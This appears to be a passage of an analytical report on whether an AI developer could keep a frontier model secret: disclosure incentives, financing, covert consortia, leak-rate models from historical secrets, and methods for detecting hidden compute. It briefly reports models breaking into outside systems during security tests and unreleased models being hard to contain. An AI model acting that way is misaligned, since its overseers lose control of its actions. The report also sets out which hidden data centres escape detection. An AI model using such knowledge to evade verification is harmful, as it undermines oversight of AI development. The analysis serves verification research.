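Replacing p with t − 0.1 and multiplying out gives t² = 0.21, so t is about 0.46 and p is about 0.36. We still have to check that the top firms would stay silent. A firm worth 1 would keep only 0.3 after disclosing, which is less than 0.36, so it stays silent, and so does every other firm above 0.9.

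| Firm's value | What it does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.46 | Stays silent | 0.36 |
| 0.46 to 0.9 | Discloses | Its value minus 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1 | Stays silent | 0.36 |

About 18% of the silent firms are among the very best, with an average value of 0.95, and investors pay the same for them as for the weak ones. If disclosure cost every firm 0.1, only firms worth less than 0.2 would gain by staying silent. When some of the best firms are silent too, any firm worth less than 0.46 gains, because investors think it might be one of the best.

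The same costs also allow a different outcome. If investors expect the best firms to disclose, they price silent firms at only 0.1. A firm worth 0.95 then prefers to disclose and keep 0.25, and so does every firm worth more than 0.2. (There is a third solution, in which investors price silent firms at about 0.23, but it is unstable.) So whether the best firms hide depends partly on what investors already take silence to mean. In an industry where secrecy is normal, a company loses less value by staying silent.

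The example assumes that disclosures are truthful and provable, that investors know the spread of values and the costs, and that each firm knows its own value. It also assumes that each firm decides once, reveals everything or nothing, and cares only about its price today minus the cost of disclosing. Real companies can disclose in part, as Anthropic did when it revealed Model 2's existence and some of its scores but kept the model in-house. The disclosure cost of 0.7 is invented, and it must be above about 0.64, or nearly two-thirds of what the best firm is worth, for all the top firms to stay silent. A company that cares mainly about its share price would rarely face a cost that large, but one that doesn't need to sell shares soon could stay silent even if disclosure cost much less.

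### Paying for a hidden project

Many large firms could afford a single training run. The Grok 4-sized run described earlier would occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for about 145 days, or roughly 350 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, at which the run would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion. But Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the experiments leading up to a run usually cost several times as much as the run.

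Staying at the frontier costs far more. Compute and infrastructure, including what is needed to serve customers, cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models, by Epoch AI's breakdown. If the split is still about the same, its research compute now costs around $24 billion a year. A company that wanted its own buildings and chips would pay about $38 billion up front for a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

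*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could keep charging for less capable models while it used its best one internally. This is the easiest way to fund a hidden system, and Anthropic's accounts show that ordinary sales can support a great deal of research. In the first half of 2026, its revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. Customers were in effect paying for most of the company's research, including work on models they could not buy.

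Selling a weaker model while hiding a better one works only while the weaker model can still compete. Late in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only dedicated model developers earning more than $1 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that customers concentrate heavily on the leaders, although the other developers differed in more than model quality and some charged much lower prices. A company with a large hidden lead can match its rivals' best public model and still keep something better for itself, but a company with a small lead would have to sell its best model or lose customers.

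Private investors can provide very large sums. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026 and had raised about $125 billion in total, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* estimates, with enormous uncertainty, that a secret burst of automated AI research would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. It compares this with private projects such as the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in current money) and the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion). But the investors in those projects and in Anthropic knew what they were funding, and Anthropic's investors could see rapidly growing sales. Investors in a hidden system would need either great faith in its founders or a confidential demonstration, and each demonstration would let more people know about the system.

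Raising money from the public requires even more disclosure. Anthropic's prospectus ran to more than 300 pages and revealed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Outside shareholders may still lack the power to demand more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by its founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI, even though the largest developers plan to spend far more than they earn. That conclusion is based on companies whose success investors can see, so it would be much weaker for a hidden project.

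Trading could in principle pay for a project without customers or outside investors, but it would take a lot of capital. A trader that earned 20% a year after costs would need $120 billion to cover $24 billion of research compute, and large orders move prices against the person placing them. A project that spent $2 billion a year would need $10 billion at the same return. Trading is therefore a more plausible way to fund a specialised system, or a single large run based on methods others have published, than a complete frontier laboratory. Of the options here, a hidden model inside a company that already sells successful AI is by far the easiest to finance.

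### A secret shared by several companies

A consortium would make the money and chips easier to find. A cloud company with spare chips could provide them to a laboratory with skilled researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so firms outside that group control a great deal of hardware. Some of the necessary relationships already exist, since OpenAI and Anthropic rely on their cloud partners' chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* shows.

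Each new member brings its own executives, lawyers, accountants and engineers, some of whom have to know what they are paying for or building. Members would also have different reasons for secrecy, so the secret would depend on the member with the least to lose from revealing it. In the worked example, one member might lose 0.7 from disclosure and another only 0.1, perhaps because the second needs to impress investors before a share sale.

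A covert consortium would also face risks under competition law. Joint research is often legal, but regulators would scrutinize an agreement between competitors to keep a product off the market much more closely. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets members of a research venture limit their liability in private antitrust cases to actual damages instead of triple damages. A covert consortium could not use this protection, because members must first notify the government, which then publishes a notice naming them and describing their field of work in general terms.

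The members may also betray one another. Suppose five companies share the value of a hidden system equally. Without penalties, a member gains by leaving with the technology if it can capture more than a fifth of that value alone. With only two members, it would have to capture more than half. The temptation to defect therefore grows with the size of the consortium. Contracts can impose penalties, but suing a defector would risk exposing the project.

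Partners in this industry are often rivals. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Nolan reported, and all three compete with it for users. These arrangements work in the open, where each side can see sales figures and go to court over a broken contract. A member of a covert consortium would find it much harder to check whether a partner was secretly using the shared system to get ahead. Such a consortium would probably work best with two or three members that each control something the others cannot easily replace, such as the chips or the research staff, so that none could carry on alone.

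## How long large technical secrets last

How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose that N people know, and that each has the same small chance r of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. If one leak is enough to expose the secret, then within t years

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−rNt)

With r at 1%, a group of 30 has a 26% chance of exposure in a year and an even chance of keeping its secret for about two years and four months. A group of 3,000 is nearly certain to be exposed within a year and has an even chance of keeping its secret for about eight days. In this formula, halving the time reduces the risk as much as halving the number of people, so a company that can finish a project quickly can tell more of its staff at the same risk.

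The 1% is only an illustration. The true rate is hard to measure because nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

### An attempt to measure the leak rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, fitted a model of this kind to three exposed conspiracies. He wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. For each case he took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%.

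| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Even at the lowest leak rate Grimes used, a Moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A conspiracy could have no more than about 2,500 members if it were to keep the risk of exposure below 5% for five years.

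Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died. This is impossible, since a secret that is out cannot become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the error, and his main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. His formula also never allows more than one expected exposure a year, however many people know the secret. This smaller problem remained even in his 2021 paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. Without that limit, the Moon hoax would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 1.8 years.

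The inputs are a bigger problem. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, and Robbins thought that only hundreds or even tens of people may have known about the program. The data determine only the product of the leak rate per person and the number of people, so if 30 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.4% a year, a thousand times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that failed, which makes leaks look more likely than they are. He adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals.

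Counting whole workforces makes the estimated leak rate too low, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes it too high. Grimes acknowledged both problems and thought the first was larger, which is plausible but can't be checked from three cases. For an organisation the size of an AI company, the uncertainty is large enough to completely change the estimate of how long a secret would last.

| People who know | Exposure within a year at Grimes's lowest rate | At his highest rate | At 1% |
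|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 7% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | 52% | Nearly 100% |

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. People confide in spouses and friends, and rumours circulate, but even outright confessions often fail to expose the secret because outsiders can't tell whether to believe them. The Manhattan Project, the largest secret project of the twentieth century, supports his argument.

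### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 125,310 people at its peak, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million had worked on it by August 1945. Most of them did not know what they were making. The public found out on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a general technical account, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

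The American atomic bomb project leaked for years during the Second World War. Its official history records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks from September 1943 onwards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most seem to have been accidental. In 1943, Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

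If 1,500 leaks came from about 125,000 people over two years, the rate was roughly 0.6% per person per year. That is close to the illustrative 1% and about 1,500 times Grimes's lowest estimate, and security officers surely missed some cases. Yet the secret held, as far as the American public was concerned. The simple model therefore needs another factor, q, for the chance that a leak reaches someone who understands it, believes it and can spread it:

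chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−qrNt)

For the project to have had even odds of surviving 1,500 leaks, q must have been about 1 in 2,200.

Wartime conditions help to explain such a low number. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Media censorship*. Compliance was voluntary and imperfect. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* described a guarded "mystery city" at Los Alamos in New Mexico, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director, and passed on reports of huge explosions and a rumour about a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, stopped follow-up stories and considered having the reporter drafted to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties. German and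 Japanese intelligence seem to have learned nothing from the article, and Wellerstein attributes some of the project's secrecy to luck.

Members of Congress could tell that the government was hiding something, but most could not find out what it was. In 1944 they approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight of them knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. But a project of that size needed land, housing and labour. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) reported that constituents were telling their representatives about it and that Congress was showing "growing restlessness and impatience". One congressman, Albert Engel, had heard stories of waste and threatened to demand an investigation, and Patterson proposed to satisfy him for a while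 with a rough breakdown of costs. Senator Harry Truman had also asked about the spending, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

Soviet intelligence learned of British and American discussions of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan District. The source was probably John Cairncross, a British official's private secretary. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, reports that Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass later passed on information from inside Los Alamos, each unaware that the other two were spying. It estimates that espionage brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months.

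The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov worked out without any spies that Britain and the United States were secretly developing an atomic bomb. He noticed that their scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Flerov recognized the significance of the missing papers because he worked in the same field and knew what those scientists would normally have published.

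### Two secrets in cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. James Ellis had the idea at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An internal GCHQ note, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, dates his report to January 1970. Ellis and his colleagues could not at first find the mathematics to make it work. Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found it about three years later, according to Simon Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*.

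GCHQ kept a piece of mathematics secret for almost 28 years. It told the public in December 1997, when it put the first of six old papers on the internet, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The number of people who knew is uncertain, but if it was 100 throughout, a leak rate of about 0.025% per person per year would give the secret an even chance of lasting that long. That is a fortieth of the illustrative 1%. Staff at an intelligence agency could plausibly leak that rarely, since they were bound by official secrecy and few journalists would have understood the mathematics.

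In 1982, Ellis met Whitfield Diffie, who had reinvented his idea and published it with Martin Hellman in 1976. Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" but still did not reveal the secret, according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*.

By that time the technique had been public for two decades, and GCHQ was keeping secret only that it had found it first. Diffie and Hellman had published a method that Williamson had also found, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, which was equivalent to Cocks's system. GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for less than seven years and a working system for about four. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. According to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis was inspired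 by wartime work by a researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories, so he was not relying on information that only GCHQ could have had.

Differential cryptanalysis followed a similar course, but a private company held the secret. The method attacks a cipher by comparing how small differences between two messages change their encrypted forms, which can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, when they were designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they strengthened the cipher against it. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Publishing the design criteria would have revealed the method, which worked against many other ciphers, and weakened the US lead in cryptography.

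The Data Encryption Standard was public, so outsiders could study it freely, and many suspected that the NSA had secretly weakened it. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis as their own discovery. They found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well, while slightly altered versions were much weaker. This strongly suggested that the designers had known about the method. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that they had. IBM and the NSA had kept the method from the public for about 16 years.

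### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen kept a technical secret for years without the help of a war, an official secrecy law or an intelligence agency. From 2006 its engineers developed software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year and eventually admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software.

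Volkswagen never said exactly how many people knew. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, it accepted that about 40 employees at the company and its subsidiary Audi had deleted documents as the scandal broke, which gives a rough idea of the number. If each of 40 people had a 1% chance of leaking the secret each year, the chance of a leak within nine years would have been 97%. As far as is known, none of them told the authorities until outsiders had found the problem.

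Those outsiders were the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, and the engineers it hired at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on real roads. The council hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean, and neither was looking for fraud. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year, and it blamed technical faults. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials about the software. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the deception public on 18 September.

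Anyone could have bought one of the cars and tested it, but for years nobody made the right measurement. Once somebody did, the company could only delay the discovery.

### Ideas, factories and products

| Secret | Who knew | Who found out first, and how | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A small part of a workforce of over 120,000, and seven or eight members of Congress | Soviet intelligence, from a source in Britain, in 1941 | 1945, when the US government used the bomb |
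| Public-key cryptography | A few government cryptographers | Academic researchers, by inventing it again in 1976 and 1977 | 1976 for the idea, 1997 for GCHQ's part |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM's design team and the NSA | Biham and Shamir, by inventing it again | 1990 for the method, 1994 for IBM's part |
| Volkswagen's software | Probably dozens of employees | University engineers, by measuring exhaust in use | 2015 |

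An idea that few people hold can stay secret for decades, because it leaves nothing to photograph and needs no supplies, but it can lose its value as a secret much sooner, when someone else has the same idea. GCHQ kept its lead in public-key cryptography for only a few years, even though very few outsiders were working in the field. Thousands of researchers at competing AI companies are looking for better training methods, so a company should expect to have a new one to itself for much less time.

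Secrets that need factories or products are harder to keep than secrets that only a few people need to know, though outsiders who notice something may not understand it. Congressman Albert Engel noticed the Manhattan Project's spending but did not know it was for a bomb. A hidden frontier model involves both kinds of secret, since only a few people may need to know the method, but the training run needs a great many chips.

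A rival power knew about work on the atomic bomb almost four years before the public and most of Congress did. Regulators also knew about Volkswagen's emissions cheating before its customers did. People with a reason to look, some expertise and a budget usually find out before everyone else. But four famous cases cannot show how often this happens, and any such list omits secrets that never came out.

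### Whether AI workers would make secrets easier to keep

AI could reduce the number of people who need to know a secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which would do most of the research. The AI workers can't go home and tell their families about the work. Their employer can record everything they read and write, and can erase their memories. Controlling human staff this closely would be expensive and would drive many of them away. In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo also expects AGI to let research continue with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed. His examples of those projects are Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, its work on drone imagery for the Pentagon, both of which reached the press in 2018. He predicts that only a few dozen people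 would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems could be trusted.

In the leak model, if each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, a group of 3,000 is almost certain to leak a secret within six months, while a group of 30 has a 14% chance of doing so. If faster research also shortened the project to three months, the smaller group's chance would fall to 7%. The argument assumes that AI systems can replace most of the research staff, that the company can keep the remaining staff from learning what the small team is doing, and that the AI workers themselves don't leak.

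Today's companies are a poor starting point for such a project because they leak often. Mythos Preview leaked about a month after it reached Anthropic's staff, without any employee having to talk. More than two dozen people then described unreleased models to Axios for an article in November 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI had 20,000 employees in total, a high guess given Anthropic's 5,300, those sources would equal about 0.1% of them. Some sources may not have been employees, but the figure is still about 300 times Grimes's lowest yearly rate, and it comes from a single article.

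A leak rate for a whole workforce may not apply to a hand-picked team. The official history of the Manhattan Project attributes its staff's discretion more to patriotism and loyalty to the troops than to fear of punishment. A small group of AI researchers who believed they were protecting their country, or who stood to become extremely rich, might be equally discreet. Others might feel the stakes obliged them to speak, especially if whistleblower law protected them.

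Colleagues outside the team would also notice changes. They might lose access to chips, stop seeing familiar people in meetings, or find that the company was getting better results than its known models could explain. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the company could give displaced staff other work to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. It also reports a reviewer's doubt that a company used to respecting its employees' wishes would reorganise itself in this way, and replies that determined executives could manage it. Even so, several thousand people would then know that something had changed, and, like Engel, they could ask questions without knowing the answer.

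The premise about the AI workers is weaker than it looks. The people who spoke to Axios said some unreleased models are already hard to contain. An AI worker might reveal a project by accident, or because it was trained to object to deception. The formula assumes that people leak independently, but copies of one model tend to behave alike. If one copy would leak in a certain situation, thousands of others probably would too, so a company could go from no leaks to a great many at once.

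If an employee does speak out, outsiders may not believe it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, written in 2025, imagines a researcher announcing online that AI had begun to speed up its own development enormously, and expects many readers to dismiss this as hype. One commenter on the essay thought the employee would need proof, such as logs of the AI at work, research it had produced or a large volume of internal correspondence. In the model, a company whose employees often talk can still keep a secret if q is low enough.

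Since 2025, it has probably become easier for an employee to convince outsiders that a company has a secret AI model. The claim that a company has a far stronger model in-house is no longer outlandish after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. An employee could also leak a computer-checked proof of a famous open problem, which outsiders could verify. They would still need documents to learn how the company was using the model and what it planned to do next.

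A secret burst of automated AI research lasting months seems somewhat unlikely but plausible. A team of 30 could well keep quiet for that long, but several thousand employees probably could not keep the secret for a year. A smaller team is much less protection against a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one willing insider or access to the company's computers, where an AI workforce would leave a written record of everything it did. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an AGI project whether or not the American public does.

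## Detecting hidden computing capacity

A large training run needs thousands of chips, which someone has to supply, house, power and cool. Outsiders can search for that hardware without help from anyone inside the company. Their chances of finding it depend mainly on the size of the project, and they are much better at finding large buildings than at learning what the computers inside are doing.

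### What a training run needs

Suppose that a project runs 10,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, and that each sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold this project would cross after 29 days. California's frontier AI law applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same chips would need more than nine months to reach. The thresholds in proposed treaties vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

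The project would matter legally, but it would be small by current standards. Leading models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The run would be only about 7% of the size of Grok 4's and would leave no compute for experiments. Final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a project that had to discover its own methods might need ten times as many chips. A developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times. But algorithms and chips keep improving, so a run that took several years would probably be overtaken by one that started later.

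The spending is easy to overlook in a large company's accounts. The run would use 24 million chip-hours, which would cost $36 million to $72 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed. Building a site would cost more. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, puts the cost of that site at $9.0 billion for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about $45,000 each. At that price, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $450 million.

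| What the run needs | Amount for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Trace it leaves | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 H100-equivalents | Sales, shipping and import records | Chip makers, server assemblers, customs |
| Electricity | About 10 MW, day and night | A steady load on the grid | The utility |
| Cooling | Equipment to remove 10 MW of heat | Cooling towers or large chillers outdoors | Satellites, aircraft, neighbours |
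| A building | About 2,000 square metres | Permits and construction work | Local officials, contractors |
| Repairs | Frequent work on chips and network links | Spare parts and technicians' visits | Suppliers |
| Staff | Often hundreds of people | Payrolls, job moves and leaks | Former colleagues, recruiters, journalists |

### Counting the chips

The supply chain for AI chips depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate total production fairly well and then ask where the chips went.

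Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten found that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, had a known corporate owner. That is 78% of the total. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world total.

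Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total chip sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. This is weaker evidence of ownership than tracking individual chips would be. The estimate for Google's holdings of its own chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a gap 140 times the size of the 10,000-chip project. Most of the unnamed owners are unremarkable, such as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, national laboratories and firms that want their own hardware.

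Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had identified the data centres for only 15% of the total. The total is also growing quickly. Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

Chip smuggling is a real test of this kind of accounting. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors and journalists have looked hard for violations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate of the true number was 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Trade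 statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

Outsiders could therefore tell that a very large number of chips had gone missing. But the documented cases cover less than half of the median estimate, and an import total does not show which building the servers went to. A diversion of 10,000 chips would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. However, these chips went to a country whose government had little reason to help American investigators, which makes them harder to trace than chips inside the United States.

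Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose replacing such estimates with direct tracking of chips. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory or at a declared data centre, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that it stayed where it should be. Alternatively, they could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world, since the delay limits how far away it can be. This works only if the owner cannot extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because fewer than 20 factories make the chips, while more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI.

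No system yet tracks every new chip, and millions of untracked chips are already in use. If inspectors had such a system, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, to find the chips that companies bought before tracking began.

### Finding the site

| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 100 days | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Very large cooling and electrical plant |
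| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment is the best visual clue. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 10 MW computing site needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers next to it would be unusual. A site a tenth as large can use the same cooling equipment as its neighbours.

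Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW and that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for this boundary is thin, because it comes from one test of a program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the boundary could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, since a program that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

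Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers first discover sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then study permits and company documents. This works well for large projects, even in China, where Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. But Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that data centres under 100 MW (ten times the size at which the image test succeeded) could add up to a significant amount of AI compute, as 404 Media reported.

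Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can see a 10 MW load that barely changes between day and night, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power as well as data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW. At 0.1 MW, a site resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. Utility records also omit any electricity that a site generates itself.

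Heat can show whether a site is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that showed activity in the cooling systems and substations of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, owned by a bitcoin mining company. An analyst could not have determined from heat alone whether the machines were mining bitcoin or training a model.

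These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that this is the least certain part of their analysis. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match the compute of the Grok 4 training run in under five months, so open research cannot rule out a hidden run as large as any publicly known in 2025.

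The sea has attracted attention as a place to hide data centres because water provides free cooling and blocks the view. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that a state could supply the 150 to 200 MW needed, but that repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Existing underwater projects are also far smaller. A partly submerged data centre near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

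Satellites would probably not detect the heat from a running underwater data centre except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce similar tones. Teague and colleagues therefore expect such a site to be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the site needs. Satellites can track these ships. They conclude that a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to hide than one underwater.

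### Combining imperfect methods

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods and note that one can cover gaps in another. Besides imagery and energy monitoring, they suggest checking customs data for unexplained chip imports and requiring banks to report unusual purchases of AI hardware. US banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and economists have used electricity consumption to check China's reported growth.

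Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, attached to the chips
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The first three need research and new equipment. The others could start much sooner, and they benefit from the size of AI projects. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier records, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. Evading these checks can create new evidence, though, if it requires unusual contractors or more people.

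Simple arithmetic shows why combining methods is attractive. If five independent methods each have a 30% chance of finding a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 60% of hidden sites take a precaution that defeats all five methods, and that each method finds 75% of the rest. Each method still finds 30% of sites overall, but together they find only 40%:

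0.4 × (1 − 0.25⁵) ≈ 40%

A smaller site is harder to detect by any method because it has less cooling equipment, draws less power, needs fewer chips and employs fewer people. A project that rents space in an existing data centre gives investigators no new building, cooling plant or grid connection to find.

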